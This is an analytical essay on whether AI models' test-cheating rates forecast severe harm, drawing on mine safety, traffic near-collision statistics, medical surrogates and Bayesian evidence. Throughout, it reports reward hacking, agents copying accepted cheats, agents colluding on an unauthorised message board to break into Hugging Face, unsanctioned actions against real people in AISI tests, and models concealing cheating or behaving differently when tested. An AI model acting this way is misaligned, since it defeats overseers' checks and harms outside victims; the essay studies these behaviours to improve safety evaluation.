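*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) studied this in 27,466 US mines from 2000 to 2012. For each mine, it used one year's incidents to predict whether the mine would have a fatal accident the next year. The table shows how much each additional incident multiplied the chance of a fatal accident.

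| Type of incident | Without allowing for hours worked | After allowing for hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury needing only medical treatment | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the apparent link was due to size, since a mine where people work more hours has more accidents of every kind. After allowing for hours worked, the less serious injuries predicted almost nothing, but the total number of working days lost or restricted was a better predictor. Mines with more than 100 such days were 2.69 times as likely to have a fatal accident the next year as mines with none, again after allowing for hours. But there were only 668 fatal accidents in the 13 years, so at most 1 mine in 41 had one, and even a mine with a bad record would usually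 have no deaths the next year.

Some of the weakness is probably because deaths often have different causes from lesser injuries and near misses. Moore and colleagues found that handling materials accounted for about a third of the injuries that led to lost or restricted workdays, but was not among the ten most common causes of death. Vehicles and other powered haulage caused 29% of deaths and less than 1% of near misses, while roof falls made up 73% of near misses and 9% of deaths. A mine that prevented handling injuries would have a much better injury record but nearly the same risk of a fatal vehicle accident.

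*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) found no discernible link between construction companies' injury rates and deaths. The paper reports using 17 years of data covering more than 3 trillion hours of work at ten companies. That total must be a mistake, because it would require about 88 million full-time workers every year, but the paper's point about noise doesn't depend on it. A company with one recordable injury in 200,000 hours might have a true rate anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66. A measurement that noisy would correlate poorly with deaths even if the underlying link were strong, so finding no correlation is only weak evidence that there is no link. Cheating rates measured on a few dozen tasks would have the same problem.

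A more promising approach is to measure the hazards that can kill. *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 utility and construction organisations. Assessors visited work sites and recorded what share of high-energy hazards, such as suspended loads, had a safeguard that would still work if someone made a mistake. Organisations with a higher share had lower rates of serious injuries and deaths over long periods. This is a correlation, and careful companies may differ in other ways. But it suggests an AI tester should pay more attention to cheating that gets past a security control than to cheating in general.

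### From near-collisions to crashes

Road engineers can estimate the crash rate at a junction where no crash has occurred by filming it and measuring how close vehicles come to hitting each other. One measure is the time between one car leaving a spot and another reaching it. A gap of three seconds is unremarkable, half a second is alarming, and zero is a crash.

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the rarest and most extreme observations. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, values beyond a high threshold follow a distribution with a known form. If y is the distance past the threshold, the chance that an observation goes at least that far is approximately:

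(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ determines how quickly extreme values become rarer. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). Engineers estimate both numbers from the near-collisions and extend the curve to the point where the gap is zero.

Suppose cameras record 200 near-collisions (gaps shorter than 1.5 seconds) each week, and σ is 0.15 seconds. A crash is a gap of zero, 1.5 seconds below the threshold. If ξ is 0, about 1 in 22,000 near-collisions would be a crash, or one crash every two years. The forecast falls to one crash a century if ξ is −0.05 and rises to three a year if ξ is 0.05. A week of filming would determine ξ only to within about 0.14 either way, too imprecise to distinguish between these forecasts. A year would narrow that to about 0.02.

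Engineers can make the estimate without crash data, which helps the defenders' case, but they still need crashes to check it. The method also assumes that crashes are the extreme end of the same process that produces near-collisions. If most near-collisions involve drivers who brake at the last moment, while most crashes involve drivers who never saw the other car, the curve could give the wrong estimate however much film the engineers collect.

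### What separated the good substitutes from the bad ones

The successful substitutes shared a cause with the severe outcome. Kidney failure is the end of the same decline that the substitute tracks, whereas many minor injuries at mines come from different activities than deaths do. Defenders of the cheating claim also propose a shared cause, a general tendency to get around rules, but they still have to show that this tendency exists and would cause severe harm.

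A continuous scale from mild to severe also helps. Kidney function and the gap between cars are both measured on one, so researchers can see how near a case came to the bad outcome and extrapolate. A cheating rate doesn't provide such a scale, since a model that cheats on 60% of its tests is not three times as close to a catastrophe as one that cheats on 20%. Testers could instead rate each incident by how much unauthorised access the model gained, but nobody knows what level of access would correspond to a catastrophe.

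Finally, a signal is more trustworthy if nobody is trying to improve it for its own sake. Drivers don't plan their journeys around the gaps that road engineers measure, but companies care about their injury rates. Bayona and colleagues note that workplaces tend to under-report injuries when incentives depend on those rates.

This last condition needs a qualification. Drug companies deliberately try to slow the loss of kidney function, yet this measure still works as a surrogate for kidney failure because they have few ways to preserve the kidneys' filtering capacity without also preventing failure. Optimising a signal is dangerous mainly when changing the signal is easier than removing the danger.

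### Training a model until the warning sign disappears

AI developers often have an easier way to improve a test result than making the model safer. If a model cheats on a test, they can train it on similar tasks and penalise the cheating they detect. This might weaken its general tendency to break rules, but it might instead teach the model to behave well only on tasks that resemble the test, or to cheat in ways that testers don't notice. The measured cheating rate falls in all three cases, but the model becomes safer only in the first.

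One of Kaur's conditions for a useful safety evaluation is that passing should be evidence of an underlying safety property "rather than of having learned to pass".

Such training can destroy most of the evidence a test provides. In the assessor's example, a low cheating rate had a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and reduced the probability of severe harm from 10% to about 5%. If developers trained all their models against the test until 98% of harmful models and 99% of harmless ones passed, the likelihood ratio for a pass would rise to 0.99. Published scores would look much better, but a pass would reduce the probability of harm only from 10% to 9.9%.

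Training could make matters worse, as the heart drugs did. If penalties for visible cheating make a model better at hiding its cheating, people may give the model more access because its scores have improved.

An outside tester can partly solve this by keeping some tests secret and using tasks that differ substantially from those in training. If cheating falls by 80% on the familiar tests but only 10% on the secret ones, most of the improvement is specific to the familiar tests. If it falls by 80% on both, the tendency to cheat has more likely weakened, although a model could still behave differently whenever it detects a test. Developers should also disclose whether they trained against a warning sign, because the same cheating rate is weaker evidence if they did.

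### Choosing analogues fairly

Critics of precursors can cite the heart drugs, and defenders can cite kidney function. Both cases are real, but either one alone is little evidence of how often precursors work.

Suppose that precursors worked in eight of the 20 comparable fields where people have used them. If someone picked three of these fields at random, the chance that all three were successes would be only about 5%. But an advocate or opponent who can choose freely will always find three fields that support their case, so their examples are almost no evidence about the other fields.

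Lists of failures have the same problem. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* mentions several besides the heart drugs. Fluoride increased bone density in people with osteoporosis, but they had more fractures. Hormone therapy after menopause improved blood fats but increased heart attacks. These cases prove that surrogates can mislead, but a list of "well-known cases" does not show how often they do.

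A fairer method is to start with a complete list compiled for another purpose. *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints* (Jordan, 2024) describes a study of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer, taken from a table published by the US Food and Drug Administration. The researchers looked for any meta-analysis (a study combining the results of several trials) that measured how well treatment effects on the surrogate matched effects on patients' health. They found none for 22 of the 37, and few of the others had strong evidence. The 22 may still be good surrogates, but the study is a better guide to the usual state of the evidence than the heart drugs or kidney function.

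Sceptics and defenders of precursor-based AI safety claims could agree on what counts as an analogue before looking at how each case turned out. They might require that people relied on the precursor before the severe outcome occurred, and that someone later compared the two. Reviewers who did not know the results could then rate each case's similarity to AI, for example by whether the system could adapt to the test. Both sides would have to report every case that qualified.

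They would also need to avoid applying a result too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors did this with the heart trial, by applying a finding about heart-attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence. A sceptic who applies the same trial to AI is extrapolating much further.

Even a fair procedure for choosing analogues would include only fields where the severe outcome has happened, usually many times, because researchers can't otherwise know whether a precursor worked. Heart patients, miners and drivers die often enough for researchers to compare forecasts with deaths and improve their measurements. The fields most like AI, where the outcome has never occurred, are left out. The success rate among known analogues may therefore be too optimistic for a new field, where nobody has had the chance to discover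 which precursors are bad.

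## Test the signal against milder failures of AI systems

Success or failure in other fields can't settle whether precursors work for AI, but researchers can test this more directly. AI systems already do things that a measurement might forecast, such as suddenly acquiring a skill in training or breaking into another company's systems. The best-controlled tests use small or simulated models, while the real incidents of 2026 are closer to what people fear but much harder to interpret.

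### A precursor inside the network

Language models sometimes acquire an ability abruptly during training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) looked inside the network to try to predict when a model would acquire induction, roughly the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If "Marta Ruiz" appears once in a document, a model with this ability will predict "Ruiz" after the next "Marta". The precursor was the previous-token head, a component that lets the model look back from each word to the one before it. Earlier research had shown that induction depends on this component.

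Howe trained 30 very small models on an artificial language, changing only the random starting point. They acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The models developed the precursor in almost exactly the same order as they acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (95% interval 0.911 to 0.995). The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps before induction, about 15% of the training the models needed to acquire it.

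A rule based on the models' overall prediction error had the same correlation of 0.977, but a median lead of only 50 steps. It ranked the models correctly because it detected the change as it was happening. Anyone who reports a high correlation for a warning sign should therefore also report its lead time.

Howe also checked for false alarms, using models that could never acquire induction. Some learned from a language without repeated patterns, and others had too few layers. The precursor never appeared in the ten models without repeated patterns. But in that simple language, looking back one word was useful only for induction. Howe then designed a "trap" language in which looking back was useful for its own sake, and trained ten more models that could not acquire induction. The precursor gave a false alarm in all ten. A stricter rule also required the model to have become slightly better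 at copying patterns. It raised no false alarms in those ten runs, and it ranked ten successful models in the right order.

The same problem could arise with cheating. A model might cheat because it has a general tendency to get around rules, or only because shortcuts paid off in one narrow kind of training task. Testers could build the equivalent of Howe's blocked models by training some models to take shortcuts only where the instructions allow it. If a test flags those models too, its warnings mean less. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that cheating learned on low-stakes tasks carries over to high-stakes tasks not seen in training.

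Howe's original forecast, that induction would follow about 975 steps after the precursor, passed two blind tests on new models but failed when the training settings changed. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled the gap. A rule based on proportions worked better:

time of induction ≈ 1.19 × time of precursor

Before a further blind test, Howe fixed a range around this figure, and all five models fell within it. Across all the experiments, the right version of the alarm never went off in 33 blocked models, though the actual false alarm rate could still be almost 9%.

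This is good evidence that a precursor can forecast something in a particular model before it happens, but weak evidence about catastrophe, because Howe studied one harmless ability in tiny models and already knew which component to look for. Howe points out that most worrying capabilities have no known precursor of this kind, and that leading companies have no collection of blocked models on which to measure false alarms.

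### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A company may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating behaviour at the larger scale from the small sample. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times might comply the next time. Each request therefore has some chance of producing the bad behaviour, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability. This probability can be measured even when it is far too small for the behaviour to show up in an ordinary test.

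Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory, the same branch of statistics that road engineers apply to near-collisions, to predict how these grow with the number of requests. If p is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, then for large n:

−log p ≈ C × n^(−k)

They estimated C and k from the ten highest values in the small sample. In an invented example, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 1,000,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. The number of zeros in the probability falls from six to four, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by two thirds. The formula then predicts a probability of about 0.2% for the top request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top request in 100,000. A behaviour that looked practically impossible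 in the test would probably appear if someone repeated the top request in 100,000 a few dozen times.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Those misses mostly involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. About a third of the forecasts were too low, so they understated the risk.

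Jones and colleagues also tested something closer to the cheating claim. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a developer might give a model for a job in sales or medicine, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. From small samples in which no instructions had led the model to prefer the bad option, they forecast how often instructions in the full set would do so. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler statistical method. They acknowledge, however, that choosing an answer in a quiz is not the same as taking an action.

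A developer could use the method to forecast how often a known kind of cheating will occur across a thousand times as many tasks. The method can't show whether cheating leads to something worse, because it forecasts the same behaviour it measures. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large samples from the same source, and did not test what happens when the conditions of use change. The incidents that followed in 2026 involved such changes, including agents that found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated.

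### Honest alone, dishonest in company

An agent's earlier cheating rate can become almost useless for predicting whether it will cheat once the agents around it change. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code to return whatever answer the test expected. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

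When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. Someone who had relied on the 7% figure would have badly underestimated how often agents cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

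The higher rate would matter less for the cheating claim if company affected every model equally, since the models would keep their order. In one of Vaid's experiments they did not:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

GPT-4.1 cheated least when there was nothing to copy, but one accepted cheat put it far above GPT-5.6 Terra. With 78 agents behind each figure, the initial difference between these two models could be due to chance, but the later one could not. (The 44% for Luna is much higher than its 7% alone, probably because of one sentence telling the agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents who saw that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team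 agents who had an empty record and did not see it.)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could have copied an accepted cheat. This result may not generalise to other Claude models or other tasks. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. The effect of seeing a cheat did not always last. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating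 spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

Vaid's experiments still measure only cheating on programming problems, so they do not show whether cheating leads to harm. But they show that one cheating rate per model is too little information. A tester should at least measure each model's cheating rate both when it works alone and when it can see that a teammate's cheat was accepted, then find out which rate better predicts what happens in real use.

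### The break-in at Hugging Face as a test

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the July 2026 break-in. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. Many of those that first looked for a way to cheat had accidentally received impossible tasks, much like Vaid's agents. The attackers seem to have targeted Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

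Less than two weeks before those tests began, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. METR reported that the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard set-up. The evaluation was meant to estimate the length of the tasks that the model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, so METR did not consider either figure reliable.

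A public cheating measurement had therefore singled out a model that soon took part in a serious incident. This is weaker evidence for the cheating claim than it seems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a different model, which was for internal use only and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's June ranking covered only public models, so it did not include this one. The agents also used OpenAI's models because OpenAI was running the tests, so no other company's model could have taken part, however much it cheated. Someone who simply predicted trouble from OpenAI's newest models, without using any cheating rates, would have done just as well.

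Tests of ability were no better a guide. OpenAI's safety report on the GPT-5.6 models says that Sol can find vulnerabilities and parts of attacks, but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself in testing. That may have been true of a single agent, but METR found that the agents in the July incident reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others.

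The break-in could still provide a much fairer test. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, in the same hacking evaluation. For each model, OpenAI could compare the model's earlier cheating rate with the share of its agents that joined the message board or the attack. All the agents would have had similar tasks and loopholes, so differences in exposure would matter much less. Investigators would have to account for when each agent started and whether its task was impossible.

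### Warnings that only insiders could see

OpenAI had stronger warnings than a cheating rate. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. These events were more like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse than a test score. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI admitted that the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

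The Next Web reports that OpenAI also found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. This partly supports the theory behind the cheating claim, that one habit learned in training can cause both small cheats and more serious violations. To test the theory properly, OpenAI would need to retrain a similar model without those rewards and see whether both kinds of behaviour became less common.

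The early signs also bear on how METR interpreted its June results. METR found the open cheating partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and disclosed it, which suggested that OpenAI would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. The break-in does not refute this argument, which was about whether OpenAI would notice catastrophic misalignment. But it shows that a company can notice a problem and still fail to contain it if the people who see the warning signs don't stop the test.

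### Anthropic's models and the AISI incident

If cheating rates predict incidents, Anthropic's models should have caused fewer incidents than OpenAI's. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July, Anthropic's models had the two lowest cheating rates of the five models tested. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

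A week later, AISI detected an incident in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by AI agents against real people and organisations during an evaluation with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents ran on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. On 30 July, Anthropic published an investigation (cited in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026) of three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. In October, Anthropic reported further unintended actions by its models.

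We should expect incidents at both companies whether or not more cheating means more risk. If incidents were proportional to AISI's cheating rates, Mythos Preview would cause about three for every five that GPT-5.6 Sol caused in the same work. A handful of incidents is too few to detect a difference that small, even if we knew the cheating rates of the exact models involved. The incidents are therefore evidence against the idea that a comparatively low cheating rate makes a developer's models safe, but they hardly affect the claim that more cheating means more risk.

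Under the risk model based on the Hugging Face break-in, capability might explain both cheating and harm. But AISI also found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and it attributes much of the difference between models to how developers train them. With only five models, this is weak evidence, but it makes it less likely that cheating rates are just a measure of capability.

Impossible tasks may be the most useful clue. AISI describes a model that persistently tried to cheat on a task made unsolvable by a configuration error. The model eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure. Vaid's agents and many of the agents in the July incident also faced tasks that nobody could complete honestly. If this pattern holds, a model's cheating rate on impossible tasks may be a better warning sign than its average cheating rate over all tasks,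 and testers could publish the rate for impossible tasks separately.

### What Gray Swan's rates can be compared with

Gray Swan's December tracker covers many more developers than AISI's tests, so it might seem a better place to look for a link between cheating and harm. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. Even at GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%, the lowest rate in the tracker, an agent would have about a one in three chance of cheating at least once in 50 opportunities.

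The tracker uses only 25 scenarios, so small differences are hard to interpret. If every scenario counts equally, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, almost the same as the 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The gap between Anthropic's models and GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore depend on a single scenario. The high rates are more robust, because Gemini 3.8 Flash would have to cheat in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to score 62.8%.

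A fair test has to compare the December cheating rates with what happens afterwards. Comparing them with the incidents of 2026, which came first, would make cheating look protective. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places, and these two companies also had some of the year's most publicised incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal model from the same family as Astra gained administrator access in a separate test run. If OpenAI then trained its later models to cheat less, the incidents helped cause the low rates.

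Differences in exposure could also distort a later comparison. If one model handled 100 million tasks and caused one incident per 10 million, while another handled 5 million and caused one per million, the first would have ten incidents and the second five, even though the second model's incident rate was ten times as high. The kind of work also matters, since an agent that writes marketing emails has fewer chances to do damage than one that manages servers.

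Reporting differs just as much. If one company finds half of its models' incidents and another finds 1 in 20, the first will report twice as many even if its models cause only a fifth as many. ITPro notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents after OpenAI did, so a sudden cluster of reports may be partly due to companies starting to look. Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, did especially badly in Gray Swan's tests, but their developers may never see what they do in use. Even METR, which investigated the July incident independently, acknowledges that it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future when it made some decisions about writing and editing its report.

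Finally, there are few incidents to compare. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, had 44 entries when it was last updated, spread over many models and uses. Researchers cannot get a larger sample by counting agents instead of incidents. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, but they shared information and assigned one another tasks, so for most purposes they count as one incident, just as the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one accident.

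### Assign the work at random

Random assignment removes most of these problems. A company that uses several AI models could choose at random which one handles each task. The models would then get similar work, with the same permissions, safeguards and monitoring. Reviewers who did not know which model had done a task would look for unauthorised actions, including attempts that a safeguard blocked. This would also improve the 2027 prediction described earlier, in which a tester flags every model that cheats on more than 10% of its tests. With Gray Swan's rates, the tester would flag Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash but none of the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the top seven. Without random assignment, any difference in harm between flagged and unflagged models could therefore be due to the developers' customers or reporting habits.

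The number of tasks needed depends on how rare the outcome is. If models that rarely cheat attempt an unauthorised action once in 10,000 ordinary tasks, and models that often cheat do so twice as often, each group would have to complete about 230,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If actual harm occurred at a hundredth of those rates, each group would have to complete about 23 million. A large company could do the first study alone, but the second would probably require cooperation between AI developers and many of their customers.

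Testing more tasks does not make up for testing too few models. With only four models, there is a 1 in 24 chance that their order would match the predicted one exactly by luck. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 between cheating and unauthorised attempts would take about 30 models, and more if many came from the same developers. Researchers should also compare models from the same developer, for example Gemini 3.8 Flash with Google's newer models, to see whether cheating still predicts unauthorised attempts among them.

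Before the study begins, the researchers should record several scores for each model:

- its average cheating rate when it works alone
- its rate on impossible tasks
- its rate after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat
- the share of its cheating that bypasses a security control

Researchers should then state which score they expect to predict unauthorised attempts best. If they choose the best score only after seeing the results, they will need to confirm it on a new set of models. Howe's trap language suggests that combining signals might work better than using any one of them, but it also gives researchers more ways to fit the results by accident.

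Even if the study succeeded, a low cheating rate would not rule out harm by other routes. Gray Swan separately measured how often attackers could take control of an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Fakti.bg reports success rates from 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A model that never cheats could still do serious damage under an attacker's control, so the researchers should record whether each unauthorised action began with such an attack.

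### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

The running example is about harmful actions "in use", but the incidents at OpenAI and AISI happened during tests. Those tests gave agents hacking tasks and relaxed some of the usual safeguards, which probably made harm more likely than in ordinary work. Testing could also make harm less likely, if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

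Researchers can't measure this effect just by counting how often a model mentions being tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another testing organisation, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. It may have noticed less often, or noticed without writing it down. Models also leave other things out of their written reasoning. The Decoder reports that in 40% of the cases where GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in AISI's tests, its reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action.

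A more direct method is to repeat real work as a test. A company could take 1,000 tasks from its logs, remove private information, and rerun them on the same model in a tester's usual set-up. If the model took unauthorised shortcuts in 20 of the original tasks but only five of the repeats, the test setting was probably changing its behaviour, and the tester's published rates would be too low. Similar counts in both would be evidence that the rates apply to ordinary work of that kind.

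This matters most for the models with the best scores. METR wrote in June that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, since they might have learned to evade detection. Gray Swan, by contrast, treats a rate near zero as the goal. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could fit either view. People who read the model's logs from ordinary work by hand should find few unauthorised attempts if it is more honest, but should find attempts that the automatic monitors missed if it has only become better at hiding them. METR argues that outsiders cannot settle this with ordinary tests before a model's release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

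## Combine the evidence by Bayesian updating

An assessor may need to combine a cheating rate, results from simulated work and a few years without a catastrophe into a single answer. Bayes' rule does this by multiplying the prior odds by a likelihood ratio for each independent piece of evidence. It helps to know first how large those ratios could be.

### How far one result can move belief

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result could change the odds, given a fixed testing budget. A test has one ceiling for reassuring results and another for alarming ones.

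If a test consists of n prompts, the most reassuring result is that none of them produces harm. A model that produces harm on a fraction p of prompts gets through one prompt safely with probability 1 − p, and through n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)^n. To compare a worrying harm rate p1 with an acceptable rate p0, the assessor divides one such probability by the other. The likelihood ratio of a clean test is therefore:

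((1 − p1) / (1 − p0))^n

A model with a harm rate of 0.001 would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.0005 would pass 77% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives Kaur's ratio of 0.77 for 520 clean prompts.

Now suppose that exactly one prompt produces harm. The worse model is twice as likely to fail on any given prompt, and the other 519 prompts are clean, so the ratio is:

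(p1 / p0) × ((1 − p1) / (1 − p0))^(n − 1)

With the same numbers, this is 2 × 0.77 = 1.54, which would raise a probability of 50% to 61%. The table applies both formulas to 520 prompts, with the acceptable rate always half the worrying rate.

| Worrying harm rate | Ratio after no failures | Ratio after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
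| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 1.995 |

When harm is rare, both models almost always pass, so a pass is very weak evidence. A failure is more informative because, although unlikely from either model, it is about twice as likely from the worse one. When harm is common, a pass is more informative than a failure. If the worse model's harm rate is 1 in 100, it should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a clean test is strong evidence that the tested model is the better one, and even a single failure favours the better model. Kaur calculates that for 520 prompts, a pass and a single failure are equally informative at a harm rate of about 1.33 in 1,000.

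How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, this regulator needs a ratio of 0.01 or less. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts if the worrying rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

### A sharper test beats a bigger one

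Adding prompts is an inefficient way to lower the ratio. Suppose a team of skilled attackers could get harmful behaviour out of 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If they try once and fail, the ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or one ninth. Kaur points out that reaching the same ratio would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

A failed attempt is strong evidence that a model is acceptable only if the attackers fail much more often against acceptable models than against dangerous ones. If the same attackers, who usually succeed against dangerous models, also succeeded against 85% of acceptable ones, five failed attempts would cut the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of about 7.6. That is less than the reduction from one failed attempt by the team that separates the two groups well.

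The 90% figure needs its own evidence. Kaur recommends measuring it on a reference model already known to have the problem, which almost no laboratory reports doing. For cheating, developers could train a model to take unauthorised actions and check how often the test catches it. But this would overestimate the catch rate if the model under examination recognises tests and the reference model doesn't. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, calculate that 1,000 clean tests would reduce even odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000 if a misaligned model misbehaved on a fixed 1% of inputs. They also conclude that the tests would provide no evidence about the model's behaviour in use if it could tell tests from use.

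How much a clean record shows also depends on whether an agent keeps its progress when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) analyses tests that split a dangerous task into steps and start the agent at each step in turn. In one example, the agent fails all ten tries at each of four steps, and the tester wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in use. The record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The agents that broke into Hugging Face shared what they learned, so one agent's failure did not erase the group's progress.

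### The cheating claim in two stages

We can split the cheating claim into two links. The mild link would mean that models flagged for frequent cheating are more likely than others to cause milder failures, and the severe link would mean that they are also more likely to cause severe ones. The numbers below are illustrative.

The first stage uses the absence of catastrophes. Suppose that a flagged model in wide use causes a severe failure at a rate of 1 in 1,000 per year if the severe link exists, and 1 in 100,000 if it does not. Twenty-five flagged models then run for two years, or 50 system-years, without a catastrophe. The likelihood ratio is:

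e^(−50 × 0.001) / e^(−50 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.95

This would lower a 50% probability to 49%.

In the second stage, testers give five flagged models from different developers some realistic work and record whether each commits a milder failure. Suppose that a flagged model fails such a test 60% of the time if the mild link exists and 20% of the time if it does not. Each failure then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and each pass has a ratio of 40 divided by 80, or one half. Four failures and one pass give:

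3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 0.5 = 40.5

Someone who began with even odds on the mild link should now be about 98% confident in it.

Inferring the severe link from the mild one requires the carry-over assumption, that a link found in milder failures also holds for severe ones. One reader gives this assumption a probability of 0.9. Another, who expects severe failures to have different causes, gives it 0.1. If we also assume, for simplicity, that there can be no severe link without a mild one, each reader's probability for the severe link is their probability for the mild link multiplied by 0.9 or 0.1. Before the test, their probabilities for the severe link are 45% and 5%. The table shows these probabilities after each possible test result.

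| Failures in five tests | Likelihood ratio | Mild link | Severe link, carry-over 0.9 | Severe link, carry-over 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 3% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.19 | 16% | 14% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 53% | 48% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 6.8 | 87% | 78% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 40.5 | 98% | 88% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 243 | 99.6% | 90% | 10% |

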